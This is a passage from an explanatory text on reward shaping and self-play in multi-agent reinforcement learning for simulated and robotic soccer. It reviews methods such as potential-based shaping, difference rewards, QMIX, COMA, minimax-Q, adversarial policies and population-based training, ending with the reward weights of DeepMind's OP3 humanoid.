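provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends. The last term is the same whatever policy the player chooses, so its best replies to the others stay the same. Since this holds for every player, any set of policies that was an equilibrium before shaping is still one afterward, and no new equilibria appear. Each player can even have a different potential. An individual touch bonus has no such protection. In the two-player game, a bonus above 0.4 removes the equilibria in which one player chases and the other finds space.

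Another game shows why the players may still end up somewhere else. A player with the ball can pass forward or dribble, while its teammate can run into space or stay. Both receive 1 for a goal, and the chances of scoring are:

| | Teammate runs | Teammate stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player passes | 0.30 | 0 |
| Player dribbles | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Passing to a teammate who runs and dribbling while the teammate stays are both equilibria. If the teammate runs only 20% of the time early in training, passing scores 6% of the time and dribbling 9%, so the player learns to dribble and the teammate learns to stay.

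A potential that is higher when the teammate is in open space can change what the pair learns. The extra rewards cancel over the whole episode, but a beginner hasn't learned this yet and gets an immediate reward for running into space. If this makes the teammate run 40% of the time, passing scores 12% of the time and dribbling 8%. The player with the ball then learns to pass, which gives the teammate more reason to run, and the pair can reach the better equilibrium. A potential that encouraged the teammate to stay close to the ball could push them toward the worse equilibrium.

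A bad potential can do more harm in a team than to a lone learner. In systems that use an image-reading model to choose potentials for Google Research Football, a poor suggestion might only slow a single striker's learning, but it could lead a team to settle on worse tactics. The theorem also does not guarantee that the players will reach any equilibrium.

### Shaping the takers

Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko tested this in practice in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* (2011). They trained the takers because several takers have to decide at the same time whether to tackle or mark a keeper. With three keepers against two takers on a 20-metre square, their takers trained without reward shaping won the ball in an average of 4.8 seconds, faster than two earlier teams of learning takers.

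They then added one of three kinds of shaping. The first encouraged all the takers to spread out, the second encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark, and the third combined the two. None of these forced a taker to behave a certain way, so the designated tackler could still learn to mark when that worked better.

The role-based version needed a different kind of potential because tackling and marking are actions. Devlin and colleagues gave potentials to pairs of states and actions, a method called *potential-based advice*:

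F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

This shifts the estimated returns of different actions by different amounts. To keep the original ranking, the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back to each estimate when it chooses an action.

Devlin and colleagues ran their main comparisons on a 50-metre square, where winning the ball took much longer, between 20 and 34 seconds in the plotted averages. They repeated each experiment at least 25 times. With two takers against three keepers, shaped takers settled on a stable way of playing sooner than unshaped ones. With three takers against four keepers, shaped takers also won the ball faster after training had levelled off. They report similar benefits with four takers against five keepers and on 40-metre squares.

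They attribute the better final result to the shaped takers' different exploration, which led the takers to a different joint policy. That fits the theory, but better final play alone does not prove that the unshaped takers had reached another equilibrium, because their learning may have stalled before reaching one. To check, a designer could retrain the unshaped takers one at a time, keeping the others fixed. If no taker could improve alone but the shaped team still played better, the unshaped team would have been in a poor equilibrium.

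### Teammates that learn to do nothing

Shared reward can also teach a player to stand still, the opposite of crowding. Researchers call this the *lazy agent* problem. Suppose a trained striker scores in 30% of attacks on its own, and a beginner joins it. At first the beginner gets in the way whenever it moves, and the chance of scoring drops to 22%. With enough practice, it could learn runs that raise the chance to 40%. But standing still keeps the chance at 30%, which is better than anything else the beginner has tried, so it learns to do that.

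Learning stalls here because the beginner never gets good enough to discover the useful runs. A designer could let it practise alone first, or give it an individual reward only early in training. Song and colleagues trained with shaped rewards and then switched to rewarding goals alone, which could also help.

Penalties for effort can also make players idle, and more training will not fix that. Suppose each player receives a reward of 1 when the team scores, and a run raises the chance of scoring by 2 percentage points but incurs a movement penalty of 0.03. The runner's expected gain is only 0.02, so it should stay put if it considers only its own reward, even though the run would raise the combined goal rewards of a five-player team by 0.10. The designer has to lower the penalty or raise the reward for a goal.

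Neither Balch's robots nor the keepers could learn to stand still while teammates earned the reward, because all three of Balch's skills sent a robot somewhere and keepers without the ball followed a fixed rule. Shared reward worked in those experiments, but that is weak evidence that it will work for players that choose every movement themselves.

A player that stands still may be helping its team by blocking a shot or keeping a defender away from the ball. To check, the designer can remove the player for a few hundred test attacks and see whether the team does worse.

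### Estimating what each player contributed

The same comparison can become part of the reward. A *difference reward* for player i is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with player i's action replaced by a default)

where a is the set of actions taken by the whole team and G is the team's result. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combine such rewards with potential-based shaping.

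If finding space is the default action in the chasing game without a touch bonus, a player that chases alone receives 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. If both chase, each receives 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, because the team would have done better if that player had found space. The shared reward would have given both players a positive reward for chasing together, 0.1 on average. The second term of the difference reward does not depend on the player's own action, so the player's best replies are the same as under the shared reward.

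The second term is hard to find. A designer who knows the chances of scoring can look it up, but in a soccer match someone would have to replay the attack with one player behaving differently. The problem is especially large in Google Research Football. If a team controls ten outfield players for 3,000 steps and scores once, it gets one point as feedback on 30,000 choices.

Several methods therefore learn to estimate contributions during training. *Value decomposition networks* (VDN) give each player its own estimate of how good its actions are and require the estimates to add up to the team's expected return. Each player can then choose its own best action without consulting the others. But a sum cannot express that finding space is useful only if a teammate chases. If the two players in the chasing game try all four combinations equally often, the sum that fits best gives these estimates:

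| | Actual chance of scoring | Best estimate from a sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both chase | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| One chases, one finds space | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Neither chases | 0 | 0.125 |

Both players would choose to chase the ball, so a method meant to solve the credit problem would make them crowd around it again. The estimates change as the players try some combinations of actions more than others, and the players may later find a better arrangement.

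QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the players' estimates in more complicated ways, but a higher estimate for one player can never lower the team's estimate. In any given situation, QMIX must therefore rank each player's actions in the same order whatever its teammate does. In the chasing game, the right order depends on what the teammate does. QMIX can correctly value player A chasing while player B finds space, but then it has to undervalue the reverse. This may not matter if the players can see who is closer to the ball, because the closer player can then chase.

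A third method, *counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients* (COMA), is closer to a difference reward. During training, a critic with access to the full game state estimates the team's return for the actions taken. To score one player's action, the method subtracts the average return over all the actions that player could have taken, weighted by how likely its current policy is to choose each, while its teammates' actions stay the same. Suppose a teammate is chasing the ball, and the team's estimated return is 0.1 if the player also chases and 0.3 if it finds space. If the player does each half the time, the average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2, so chasing scores 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and finding space scores 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. The method therefore discourages the player from joining the chase, even though the team sometimes scores when both players chase.

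Nagai's *COMAアルゴリズムによるサッカーゲームの戦略的行動学習* applies COMA to Google Research Football to help individual players choose their actions. The method depends on the critic's estimates for actions the player did not take. The critic has little basis for those estimates early in a full match, when hardly any attack has led to a goal. Dividing credit does not make goals more frequent, so a team may still need shaping or easier starting positions.

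### Two humanoids on each side

With jointed robots, learning to cooperate can also affect how well each player moves. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions preliminary two-against-two experiments by the Google DeepMind team that trained the OP3 humanoid to play one-against-one. The players learned a simple division of labour, in which a player did not approach the ball if a teammate was closer to it, but their movements were less agile than those of the one-against-one players.

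The team gives no scores or speeds for these experiments and does not explain the loss of agility. Players may get less practice at sprinting, turning and kicking when they leave the ball to a teammate, or they may move more carefully to avoid collisions when four robots share the pitch. Testing a player trained in two-against-two alone with the ball could separate these explanations. If it still moved slowly, lack of practice would be the more likely cause and extra solo training might help, whereas if it sped up, the crowded pitch would be more likely.

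The second player may also not have been helping just because it stayed away from the ball. It might have been waiting for a rebound, covering the goal or doing nothing useful. Comparing the pair's results with those of one active robot and one switched-off robot would show whether the division of labour improved the results.

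## Training against opponents and copies of oneself

An attacker can receive exactly the right reward for goals and still learn a weak way of scoring them, because what works depends on the opponent. Suppose an attacker near the goal picks a side on which to pass the last defender, and the defender picks a side to block at the same moment. The attacker's chances of scoring are:

| | Defender blocks left | Defender blocks right |
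| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker goes left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Attacker goes right | 0.6 | 0 |

If the defender in training always blocks right, the attacker learns to go left every time and scores in 90% of attacks, but it never scores against a defender that blocks left. The reward is correct, and more training against the first defender would only reinforce going left.

The attacker can protect itself by choosing a side at random. If it goes left with probability p, it scores with probability 0.6(1 − p) when the defender blocks left and 0.9p when the defender blocks right. The two are equal at p = 0.4, where the attacker scores 36% of the time whatever the defender does, compared with 90% when it goes left unblocked. It goes left, its better side, less often than right because a defender could otherwise hold it below 36% by blocking left.

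### Grid soccer and the predictable attacker

Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), built a small soccer game around this problem. Two players play on a 4-by-5 grid. On each turn, both choose to stand still or move one square north, south, east or west, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. A good defender therefore stands where the attacker wants to go. A player earns one point for carrying the ball into the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

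In some positions, a defender who knows the attacker's next move can keep blocking the attacker forever. Littman gives an example in which the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing randomly between standing still and moving south.

Ordinary *Q-learning* cannot learn to do this. It estimates the return Q(s, a) from each action a in each state s, and the finished player always takes the action with the highest estimate. Littman's alternative, *minimax-Q*, also records the opponent's action o, and it values a state by

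V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ]

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a. The best π is the one that gives the highest value when the opponent makes the most damaging reply. In the example of the last defender, the four chances in the table are the values of Q(s, a, o), the best π gives going left a probability of 40%, and V is 0.36.

Littman trained four players for a million steps each. With each algorithm, one player trained against an opponent that moved at random and one against another learner of the same kind. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new Q-learning challenger to beat it. The table shows the share of games each player won, leaving out draws:

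| Algorithm and training opponent | Against a random player | Against a hand-written player | Against its challenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-Q, random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

Results against the random opponent did not distinguish the four players. Results against the hand-written opponent were misleading, because the Q-learner that beat it so often had happened to learn a defence that worked perfectly against that opponent. Only the games against the challengers revealed that the Q-learners attacked predictably. Minimax-Q should in theory break even with any opponent, so its 37.5% win rate means that its training had not finished.

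The Q-learner that had trained with another learner was better than its lack of goals suggests. In 100,000 steps against its challenger, it scored no goals and conceded about 1,200. The better minimax-Q player scored about 1,650 and conceded about 2,750, so their goal differences were almost the same, at about −1,200 and −1,100. The first Q-learner defended well, but a challenger could shut down its attack completely. The other Q-learner, which had trained only against random moves, conceded about 5,500.

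In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls an objection to freezing the policies. A player that keeps learning can drop a habit once an opponent starts to exploit it, so it may not need to act at random. Littman thinks testing with frozen policies and testing with learning ones both have their place. A team that fixes its robots' policies before a match plays that match with frozen policies. Littman also acknowledges a second flaw. An uncooperative training opponent may keep the learner from ever reaching many positions, and the learner can then play very badly in them.

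### Fading out the shaping reward

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, gave their players a shaping reward at the start of training and then removed it. They did this because a simulated humanoid that cannot yet stand will not score by accident, especially against a goalkeeper, whereas players on a 20-square grid do so often enough to learn.

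One of their contests, kick-and-defend, is a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids. The kicker gets +1,000 for a goal and −1,000 for a failure. The goalkeeper gets the reverse, and it loses if it strays more than 3 units from the goal. At time step t the players receive

reward = α × (shaping reward at t) + (1 − α) × (result, if the game ends at t)

The weight α falls linearly to zero over the first 1,000 rounds of training, or the first 500 in the other contests, after which the reward depends only on the result. Bansal and colleagues say the shaping typically lasted for 10–15% of a training run.

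The largest part of the shaping reward gives a player 5 points for each step it stays upright and takes away 5 for each step it is down. Ignoring discounting, a win is worth as much as 22 steps of standing when α is 0.9, 200 steps when α is 0.5 and 1,800 steps when α is 0.1. The players therefore learn to balance first, and as α falls, the reward for balancing gradually becomes small compared with the reward for winning.

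Bansal and colleagues also trained players that received the full shaping reward throughout training, along with the reward for the result. They matched these players against those with faded shaping over 800 games at various points in training, and the players with faded shaping won by a clear margin. Goalkeepers with permanent shaping learned to stand up but not to defend. Kickers with permanent shaping carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it, and a goalkeeper trained with fading stopped them easily.

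The formula may explain why they carried the ball. On every step, the kicker loses one point per unit of its distance from the ball and one per unit of the ball's distance from the goal. Because the weights are equal, a kick forward gains nothing unless it leads to a goal, a problem that Hausknecht and Stone's factor of 3 avoided. Carrying the ball reduces the second penalty without increasing the first.

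The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the reward, because the players in each group also trained against each other. The kickers with permanent shaping had therefore practised against goalkeepers that just stood there. A bad reward for one player makes it a bad training opponent for the other, which may explain part of the margin.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged throughout training, whereas fading only requires the reward to be correct at the end. A designer who uses fading can therefore start with crude shaping, provided that the players can unlearn the behavior they learned from it. Fading is easy to apply and has spread beyond soccer. *CompetEvo* (2024), for example, uses the same linear fade for simulated fighters.

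Bansal and colleagues kept some extra rewards throughout training. A goalkeeper that kept the ball out earned an extra 500 if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was standing at the end. They included these bonuses to make the goalkeeping look more realistic. Without them, a goalkeeper that lay on the ground while the kicker missed would have earned as much as one that made a standing save.

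### Which old copies to play against

In self-play, the designer also has to choose which version of the opponent a player trains against. Bansal and colleagues found that always using the latest version made training unstable, because one player got ahead early and the other then lost so consistently that it could not recover. Drawing opponents at random from older versions worked better.

They measured the effect in sumo, where each player tries to knock the other down or out of a ring. They trained players with four different pools of opponents and matched them against one another. The table gives each group's average results against the other three:

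| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Four-legged wins | Four-legged losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of training | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half | **63%** | **17%** | 36% | 41% |
| All of training | 35% | 54% | **50%** | **32%** |

Bansal and colleagues suggest that results differ between the two bodies because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns very little from playing against it. An untrained four-legged robot stays up and is still an obstacle in a small ring. They did not repeat the test in kick-and-defend, but humanoid goalkeepers also start out unable to stand.

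The Google DeepMind team that trained the small OP3 humanoid compared three pools of opponents for one-against-one soccer: the oldest quarter of the player's saved copies, all of its saved copies, and six fixed opponents. The first pool uses only old copies, whereas the best humanoid pool in sumo favored recent ones. Old copies are usually weaker, so the current player scores more often and gets more reward to learn from. The pool also changes slowly, which should keep training steady. But the player seldom faces its own latest tactics.

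Using all the copies adds those tactics but makes matches harder. Six fixed opponents offer variety from the start but never improve, so a player may memorise six sets of habits, as the attacker in the first example memorised one. A designer choosing among these pools should first check whether the early copies can play at all. If they mostly fall over, the sumo results are a reason to leave them out.

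A player can also adapt too closely to the current and past versions of a single training opponent. Bansal and colleagues saw this in long runs, where win rates swung back and forth as each player adjusted to the other. They then trained three policies together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. In humanoid sumo, the best player from such a group did much better than the best of three trained separately. Group training made little difference for the four-legged robots, perhaps because separate runs had already produced similar players.

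The choice of starting position can cause the same problems as the choice of opponent. Kickers that always found the ball in one place learned to kick only from there, while kickers that faced fully random positions from the beginning of training never learned to kick. Gradually increasing the variation solved both problems.

### The goalkeepers that never stood up

Bansal and colleagues published their finished players, which no longer learned, and in *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for opponents that could beat them. In kick-and-defend, the new goalkeepers never stood up. They lay contorted on the ground and hardly tried to block the ball, but still beat most of the kickers more often than the original goalkeepers had.

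Some of those wins came from the kickers' own failures, since a goalkeeper that did nothing or moved at random won as many as 30–50% of shoot-outs. The contorted goalkeepers won much more often. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the kickers could cope with merely unfamiliar behaviour but failed when they saw these particular postures.

The clearest figures come from a related contest in which a runner has to get past a blocker. A blocker that never stood up won 86% of games, while an ordinary blocker won 47% against the same runner. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the fallen blocker but lost 78% against the ordinary one. The fallen blocker had therefore been winning through its effect on what the runner observed. The shoot-outs followed a similar pattern.

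The strange goalkeepers were rewarded for winning and penalized for anything else, and they won by lying down. The fault was in the kickers, not the reward. Training had left the kickers with a serious weakness that their usual opponents never exploited. Bansal and colleagues' permanent bonuses may have contributed, because they gave the original goalkeepers a reason to stay on their feet and touch the ball, so the kickers would have had little practice against a skilled opponent that did neither. Gleave and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the runner, whose usual blocker also had to be standing to earn its full reward but had no bonus for contact.

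Self-play is supposed to prevent such weaknesses. At equilibrium, no other goalkeeper could have done better against the same kicker. The new goalkeepers did better after less than 3% as much training as the kickers, so the original pairs had not reached equilibrium. Beating its own past copies shows only that a player can handle the kinds of play those copies used.

Retraining the runner only partly helped. Training against the fallen blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Training against both worked better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, compared with 48% before. Gleave and colleagues then found new opponents that beat the retrained runners by tripping them, whereas the fallen blocker had won without touching the runner. Retraining therefore seems to have removed one kind of weakness and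 left another.

This supports using Littman's test in soccer design. A finished policy's record against past copies or a built-in team is weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

### Letting match results set the shaping weights

Bansal and colleagues chose in advance how quickly the shaping should fade. *Population-based training* makes such choices through competition between agents. Many agents learn at the same time, each with its own weights on the shaping rewards, and the algorithm periodically replaces a losing agent with an altered copy of a better one.

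Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used this method for two-against-two soccer between simple bodies, each a ball with two fixed arms. A match lasts up to 45 seconds and ends with the first goal. Each agent learns from

Σ αⱼ × (discounted sum of reward j, using its own discount factor γⱼ)

Each agent receives a reward for scoring, a penalty for conceding, and rewards for its own speed toward the ball and the ball's speed toward the opponents' goal. Each of these four terms has its own discount factor, so an agent can give weight to a goal far in the future while counting the reward for chasing the ball only over a short time.

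Liu and colleagues trained 32 agents and drew four at random for every match. They rated each agent with Elo, the chess rating system, which turns wins and losses into a score that predicts who will win. At intervals, they compared an agent with another one picked at random. If the agent's predicted chance of winning was below 47%, a deficit of about 21 Elo points, they replaced its neural network with a copy of the other agent's. They also copied each of the other agent's settings with a probability of one half, then changed some settings slightly at random.

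Shaping rewards do not count toward the ratings, so an agent that earns a lot of reward for running at the ball but loses its matches will be replaced, along with its reward weights. This works like the two nested loops of an automatic reward search, except that the weights change while the agents learn, so no set of weights needs its own training run. The method therefore produces a schedule of weights that change during training instead of a single fixed set.

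The weight on the reward for running toward the ball quickly fell relative to the others. The penalty for conceding fell toward zero at first and rose again late in training, so the agents learned to score before they learned to defend. The discount factor for running toward the ball went down. Those for goals and for moving the ball toward the goal went up, which made the agents consider more distant consequences.

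Teamwork followed a similar course, although none of the four rewards was for passing. Early on, both teammates chased the ball and were at least five metres apart less and less often. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as long interceptions. Liu and colleagues also tested a player with the ball against two opponents, with a free teammate to the left or right. In 100 trials for each side, an early version of the player completed 0 passes to the left and 31 to the right. After 16 times as much training, it completed 76 to the left and 56 to the right.

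Liu and colleagues say that the changing weights counteracted the harm that shaping can do, but every version of their agents with shaping rewards also had evolving weights. Without a fixed-weight version for comparison, nobody can tell whether the agents stopped chasing the ball because the weights fell or would have learned to pass anyway as their opponents improved.

Selecting on match results also has a weakness, because the results depend on who else is in the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock gets a high rating if most of the others choose scissors. Something similar happened among ten teams that Liu and colleagues used for evaluation. Team A avoided defeat in 59.7% of its matches against B, B in 71.1% against C, and C in 65.3% against A. B had the highest Elo rating of the ten and A only the fifth highest, despite A's record against B.

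Comparing agents too early, like using short runs in an automatic search, risks replacing an agent whose reward weights would have produced better results later. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by letting every agent learn from two billion frames before its first comparison.

### Humanoid teams and the limits of tuning

The same approach worked with full humanoid bodies. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, each of three populations had 16 players, and every match pitted two copies of one player against two copies of another. Before these matches, the players learned human-like movement from recordings of people and practised separate drills such as dribbling and shooting. Population-based training then adjusted the weights and discount factors of the shaping rewards, and how closely each player stuck to what it had learned in the drills.

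The researchers replaced Elo with *Nash averaging* to avoid the rock-paper-scissors problem. This method finds the mix of players from the population that no member can beat on average. It then scores every player against that mix, so adding copies of a weak player does not raise the scores of players who beat it.

They also rewarded only the teammate closest to the ball for running to it, whereas the 2019 work rewarded every player. This should have discouraged crowding, but the players still crowded during roughly the first 24 hours of training, perhaps because each gained by overtaking its teammate and becoming the closest.

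The researchers measured crowding with

division of labour = 1 − (time with both teammates within 2 m of the ball) / (time with at least one within 2 m)

The value fell during that first day, then rose above 0.85 by the end of about six weeks of training. By then, both players were near the ball for less than 15% of the time that at least one was. The second player often ran upfield and waited for a pass.

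Passing was still modest, with about 6% of touches being passes of at least five metres. In a situation set up to favour a pass, the player with the ball kicked toward its teammate's side 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These are signs of cooperation, but human players with a free teammate would do much better.

Unlike the shaping reward for Bansal and colleagues' players, this one did not fade out. In one attack that the researchers examined, the reward for running to the ball still made up most of a trained player's expected return, though the share from scoring grew as the player prepared to shoot. A permanent shaping reward can therefore coexist with good team play, at least when competition determines its weight.

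The researchers then tried to encourage teamwork directly by adding a reward for kicking the ball toward a teammate and another for spreading out to control more of the pitch. Teams trained with these rewards played reasonably well but generally worse than those trained without them. Their running and ball control were similar, but the ball moved toward the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average.

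One explanation is that the new rewards competed with attacking. Selection on match results should have corrected this by lowering their weights, but apparently it did not do so well enough. The researchers suspect that 16 players were too few to tune the larger set of settings, since each extra reward adds a weight and a discount factor. If so, a designer cannot add every plausible reward and rely on selection to discard the bad ones.

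Adding more agents to a population does not necessarily make it hard to exploit, because they may all share a weakness that none has learned to use. Gleave and colleagues suggest continually adding new agents and training them for a long time against a fixed opponent, so that they have a chance to find such weaknesses.

### A league with human supervision

Song and colleagues separated shaping from competition in Google Research Football. They first trained policies on varied shaped rewards, then moved them into a league, a pool of teams that train against one another, where only goals were rewarded. The shaping rewards therefore determined which styles entered the league but did not directly influence which ones did well there.

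This order has an advantage over fading the shaping for a single pair of players. If every team starts from the same shaping reward, they are all likely to pick up the same bad habits, and none of them will learn to exploit those habits in the others. A team that learned to hold the ball and a team that learned to tackle challenge each other more from the start.

Even so, Song and colleagues had to remove bad behaviour by hand. When a league scores only goals, any strategy that beats the current members survives, including tricks that exploit a quirk of the game engine or one opponent's mistake. It is easier for a person watching the matches to spot these tricks than for a designer to write a penalty for each. But that person is adding an objective that is not in the reward, and someone else might remove different behaviours. For example, a strict supervisor at RoboCup-98 could have rejected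 Darwin United's offside trap.

### Self-play and the humanoids of 2026

Much of the recent work on full-size humanoids trains skills that a robot can practise without an opponent. *SkillX* (2026) trains one policy to dribble, trap and shoot on command and runs it on a real Noetix E1 robot. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) also combines moving, dribbling, trapping and kicking in a single policy for a real humanoid. Something else has to decide when to dribble and when to shoot. However well the robot carries out those decisions, if they are predictable, an opponent can exploit them as easily as Littman's challengers did.

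Self-play could train that decision-making, and it can also serve as a test. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), two copies of a trained policy played each other in a simulator and kept the ball going for up to 25 consecutive returns. The copies had not trained against each other, which the paper leaves to future work. A long rally is good evidence that the robot can return the ball reliably, but weaker evidence of how well it would compete, because a player who wants to win tries to end the rally. Similarly, two soccer robots passing smoothly to each other would show very little about how either copes with a tackle.

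## Balancing reward terms for a humanoid player

A humanoid has to stay on its feet before tactics can help it, so its designer usually rewards standing, running and reaching the ball as well as scoring, and has to choose a weight for each reward. Google DeepMind's one-against-one soccer with the small OP3 robot is an unusually well-documented example. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 preprint published in *Science Robotics* in 2024, gives every weight and reports what the robots learned when the researchers left out parts of the training.

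### Two skills, then a match

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained the robot in simulation on a pitch 5 metres by 4 metres, with goals 0.8 metres wide. Ramps around the edge return the ball to play. The policy sets target angles for the robot's 20 joints 40 times a second. Its inputs are the joint angles, the body's tilt and motion, and the positions of the ball, the opponent and both goals. A match ends with the first goal or after 50 seconds.

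In the first of two training stages, Haarnoja and colleagues trained separate policies for playing soccer and for getting up. The soccer policy learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately and stayed down. Episodes ended whenever the learning robot fell, so this policy never had to get up. The get-up policy started on the ground. The researchers took key poses from the robot's existing hand-written routine for standing up and rewarded the policy for matching targets between one pose and the next.

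In the second stage, a single policy learned the whole match against earlier copies of itself. It started each episode on its front, on its back or standing, with equal probability. At first it imitated the two skills, a technique called *policy distillation*. Each update looked for a policy π that maximised

(1 − λ) × (estimated return of π) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_skill)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the skill. π_skill is the soccer skill when the robot is upright and the get-up skill otherwise. Each skill has its own λ. While the estimated return is below a chosen threshold, λ rises toward 1 and the policy mostly copies the skill. Once the return passes the threshold, λ falls to 0 and the policy learns from the reward alone. Bansal and colleagues removed their shaping on a fixed schedule, but here the guidance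 ends when the robot plays well enough without it.

The soccer skill took 158 hours to train, the get-up skill 14 and the full match 68.

### What the weights add up to

At each step, the robot receives a weighted sum of these terms:

| Term | Value before weighting | Weight, soccer skill | Weight, full match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | +1 for a goal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conceding | −1 for a goal | 0 | 1,000 |
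| Forward velocity | Speed in m/s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Velocity toward the ball | Speed in m/s | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interference | Up to −1 for moving at an opponent within 1 m | 1 | 1 |
| Down or out of place | −1 on the ground, off the pitch or in the goal area | not used | 0.5 |
| Upright posture | 0 to +1 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Knee torque | Minus the torque | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The get-up skill is rewarded only for matching its target pose. In the full match, a robot that is down or out of place loses all its positive rewards, so a goal it scores from the ground earns no reward.

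The weights are hard to compare directly, because a goal pays once and most other terms pay 40 times a second. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a reward loses a third of its value for every second of delay. Some typical behaviours are then worth roughly this much in the full match:

| Behaviour | Discounted reward from that behaviour alone |
| --- | --- |
| Scoring in 5 seconds | 134 |
| Running forward at 0.57 m/s forever | 5.7 |
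| Standing upright forever | 2 |
| Scoring in 20 seconds | 0.3 |
| Falling and getting up in 0.73 seconds | −13 |
| Lying on the ground forever | −50 |

The figures in those two rows come from the finished policy's running speed and get-up time. "Forever" is practically the same as a full 50-second match, because a reward 50 seconds away is worth almost nothing.

By this measure, a goal about 13 seconds away is worth the same as running forever, and a more distant goal is worth less. Even when a goal is far off, the robot can collect both rewards by running toward the ball, so it won't necessarily just jog around the pitch. Once it has a chance to score, it is choosing between 1,000 points and 5.7. The table compares only the sizes of the rewards, and what a robot learns also depends on which of these behaviours it discovers.

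The critic may also undervalue goals. Haarnoja and colleagues limited its estimates to between −150 and 150. If that range is in the same units as the weights, the critic values a goal at about 150, and its estimates for earlier moments build on that lower figure. It would then value a goal 5 seconds away at about 20, and the break-even point with running would drop from 13 seconds to about 8.

The interference penalty is larger than one would expect from its weight. A player that moves straight at a nearby opponent for one second can lose 33 points, about the value of a goal 8 or 9 seconds away. The discount factor is also easy to misread. In a simulator with ten steps per second, the same γ of 0.99 would make a goal 5 seconds away worth 605 instead of 134. A designer who copies a reward from one platform to another therefore has to adjust γ for the length of a step.

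### Rolling and standing still

Haarnoja and colleagues tested whether the separate skills were necessary with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. They trained robots on the full match without those skills, and tried this with two rewards.

When the reward depended only on goals scored and conceded, the robots never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. With the shaped reward, which included a penalty for being on the ground, they got up and stood still. They never learned to walk or score, even though the shaped reward also included terms for moving forward and toward the ball.

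The robots that stood still had clearly stalled in their learning, since the finished player earned far more from the same reward. The reward weights may explain why. A robot earns about 1.9 points for one second of running, and a fall loses it about 13, even if it gets up as quickly as the finished player. Trying to run for a second therefore lowers the expected reward if it leads to a fall more than about 15% of the time, and a beginner falls much more often than that.

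Rolling is harder to classify. Haarnoja and colleagues call it a local optimum, meaning that small changes make it worse although a very different behaviour would be better. On that view, learning had stalled here too. A walking robot reaches the ball sooner and can defend better, so it should earn more from the same goal reward. But if the designer wants the robot to walk even when rolling scores as often, the goal-only reward is also misspecified.

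Neither behaviour looks like a poor equilibrium, since a robot that learned to walk and shoot would benefit immediately even if its opponent did not change. Simulator mismatch does not explain the failures either, because both occurred in the simulator.

The shaped reward discouraged rolling by deducting half a point per step from a rolling robot and giving it nothing for a goal. The same penalty punished falling so heavily that the robots stopped experimenting with movement. Training the soccer skill separately avoids this because a fall there ends the episode. A robot that was standing still loses at most 1.5 points of future posture reward by falling, which is little enough for it to try running. When it faces the larger penalty in the full match, it already has a running policy to copy. This explanation follows from the reward weights, but nobody has tested it. A designer could test it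 by training without the separate skills and gradually raising the penalty for being down.

Haarnoja and colleagues found that they needed at least these two skills, and deliberately added no others so that the robot could discover its own way of playing. The finished robot's running varied a lot with the situation, but its way of getting up hardly varied. They think the hand-written get-up routine may be the reason. Distillation also requires someone to decide which skill applies in each state. That is easy when one skill is for standing robots and the other for fallen ones, but it would be harder for dribbling and shooting.

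### Two small rewards for speed

Haarnoja and colleagues also removed the two velocity rewards, separately and together:

| Change | Soccer skill | Full match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for forward velocity | Did not learn at all | Learned less well |
| No reward for velocity toward the ball | Learned more slowly at first, then ended slightly better | Ended slightly worse |

A smaller weight on forward velocity slowed early learning of the soccer skill but slightly improved its final performance, as did removing the reward for approaching the ball.

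The forward-velocity reward is tiny compared with the reward for a goal, but a beginner has not scored any goals. Until it scores one, the few hundredths of a point per step for moving may be its strongest incentive to do anything other than stand. A shaping reward therefore has to be large enough to stand out from the other rewards a beginner receives.

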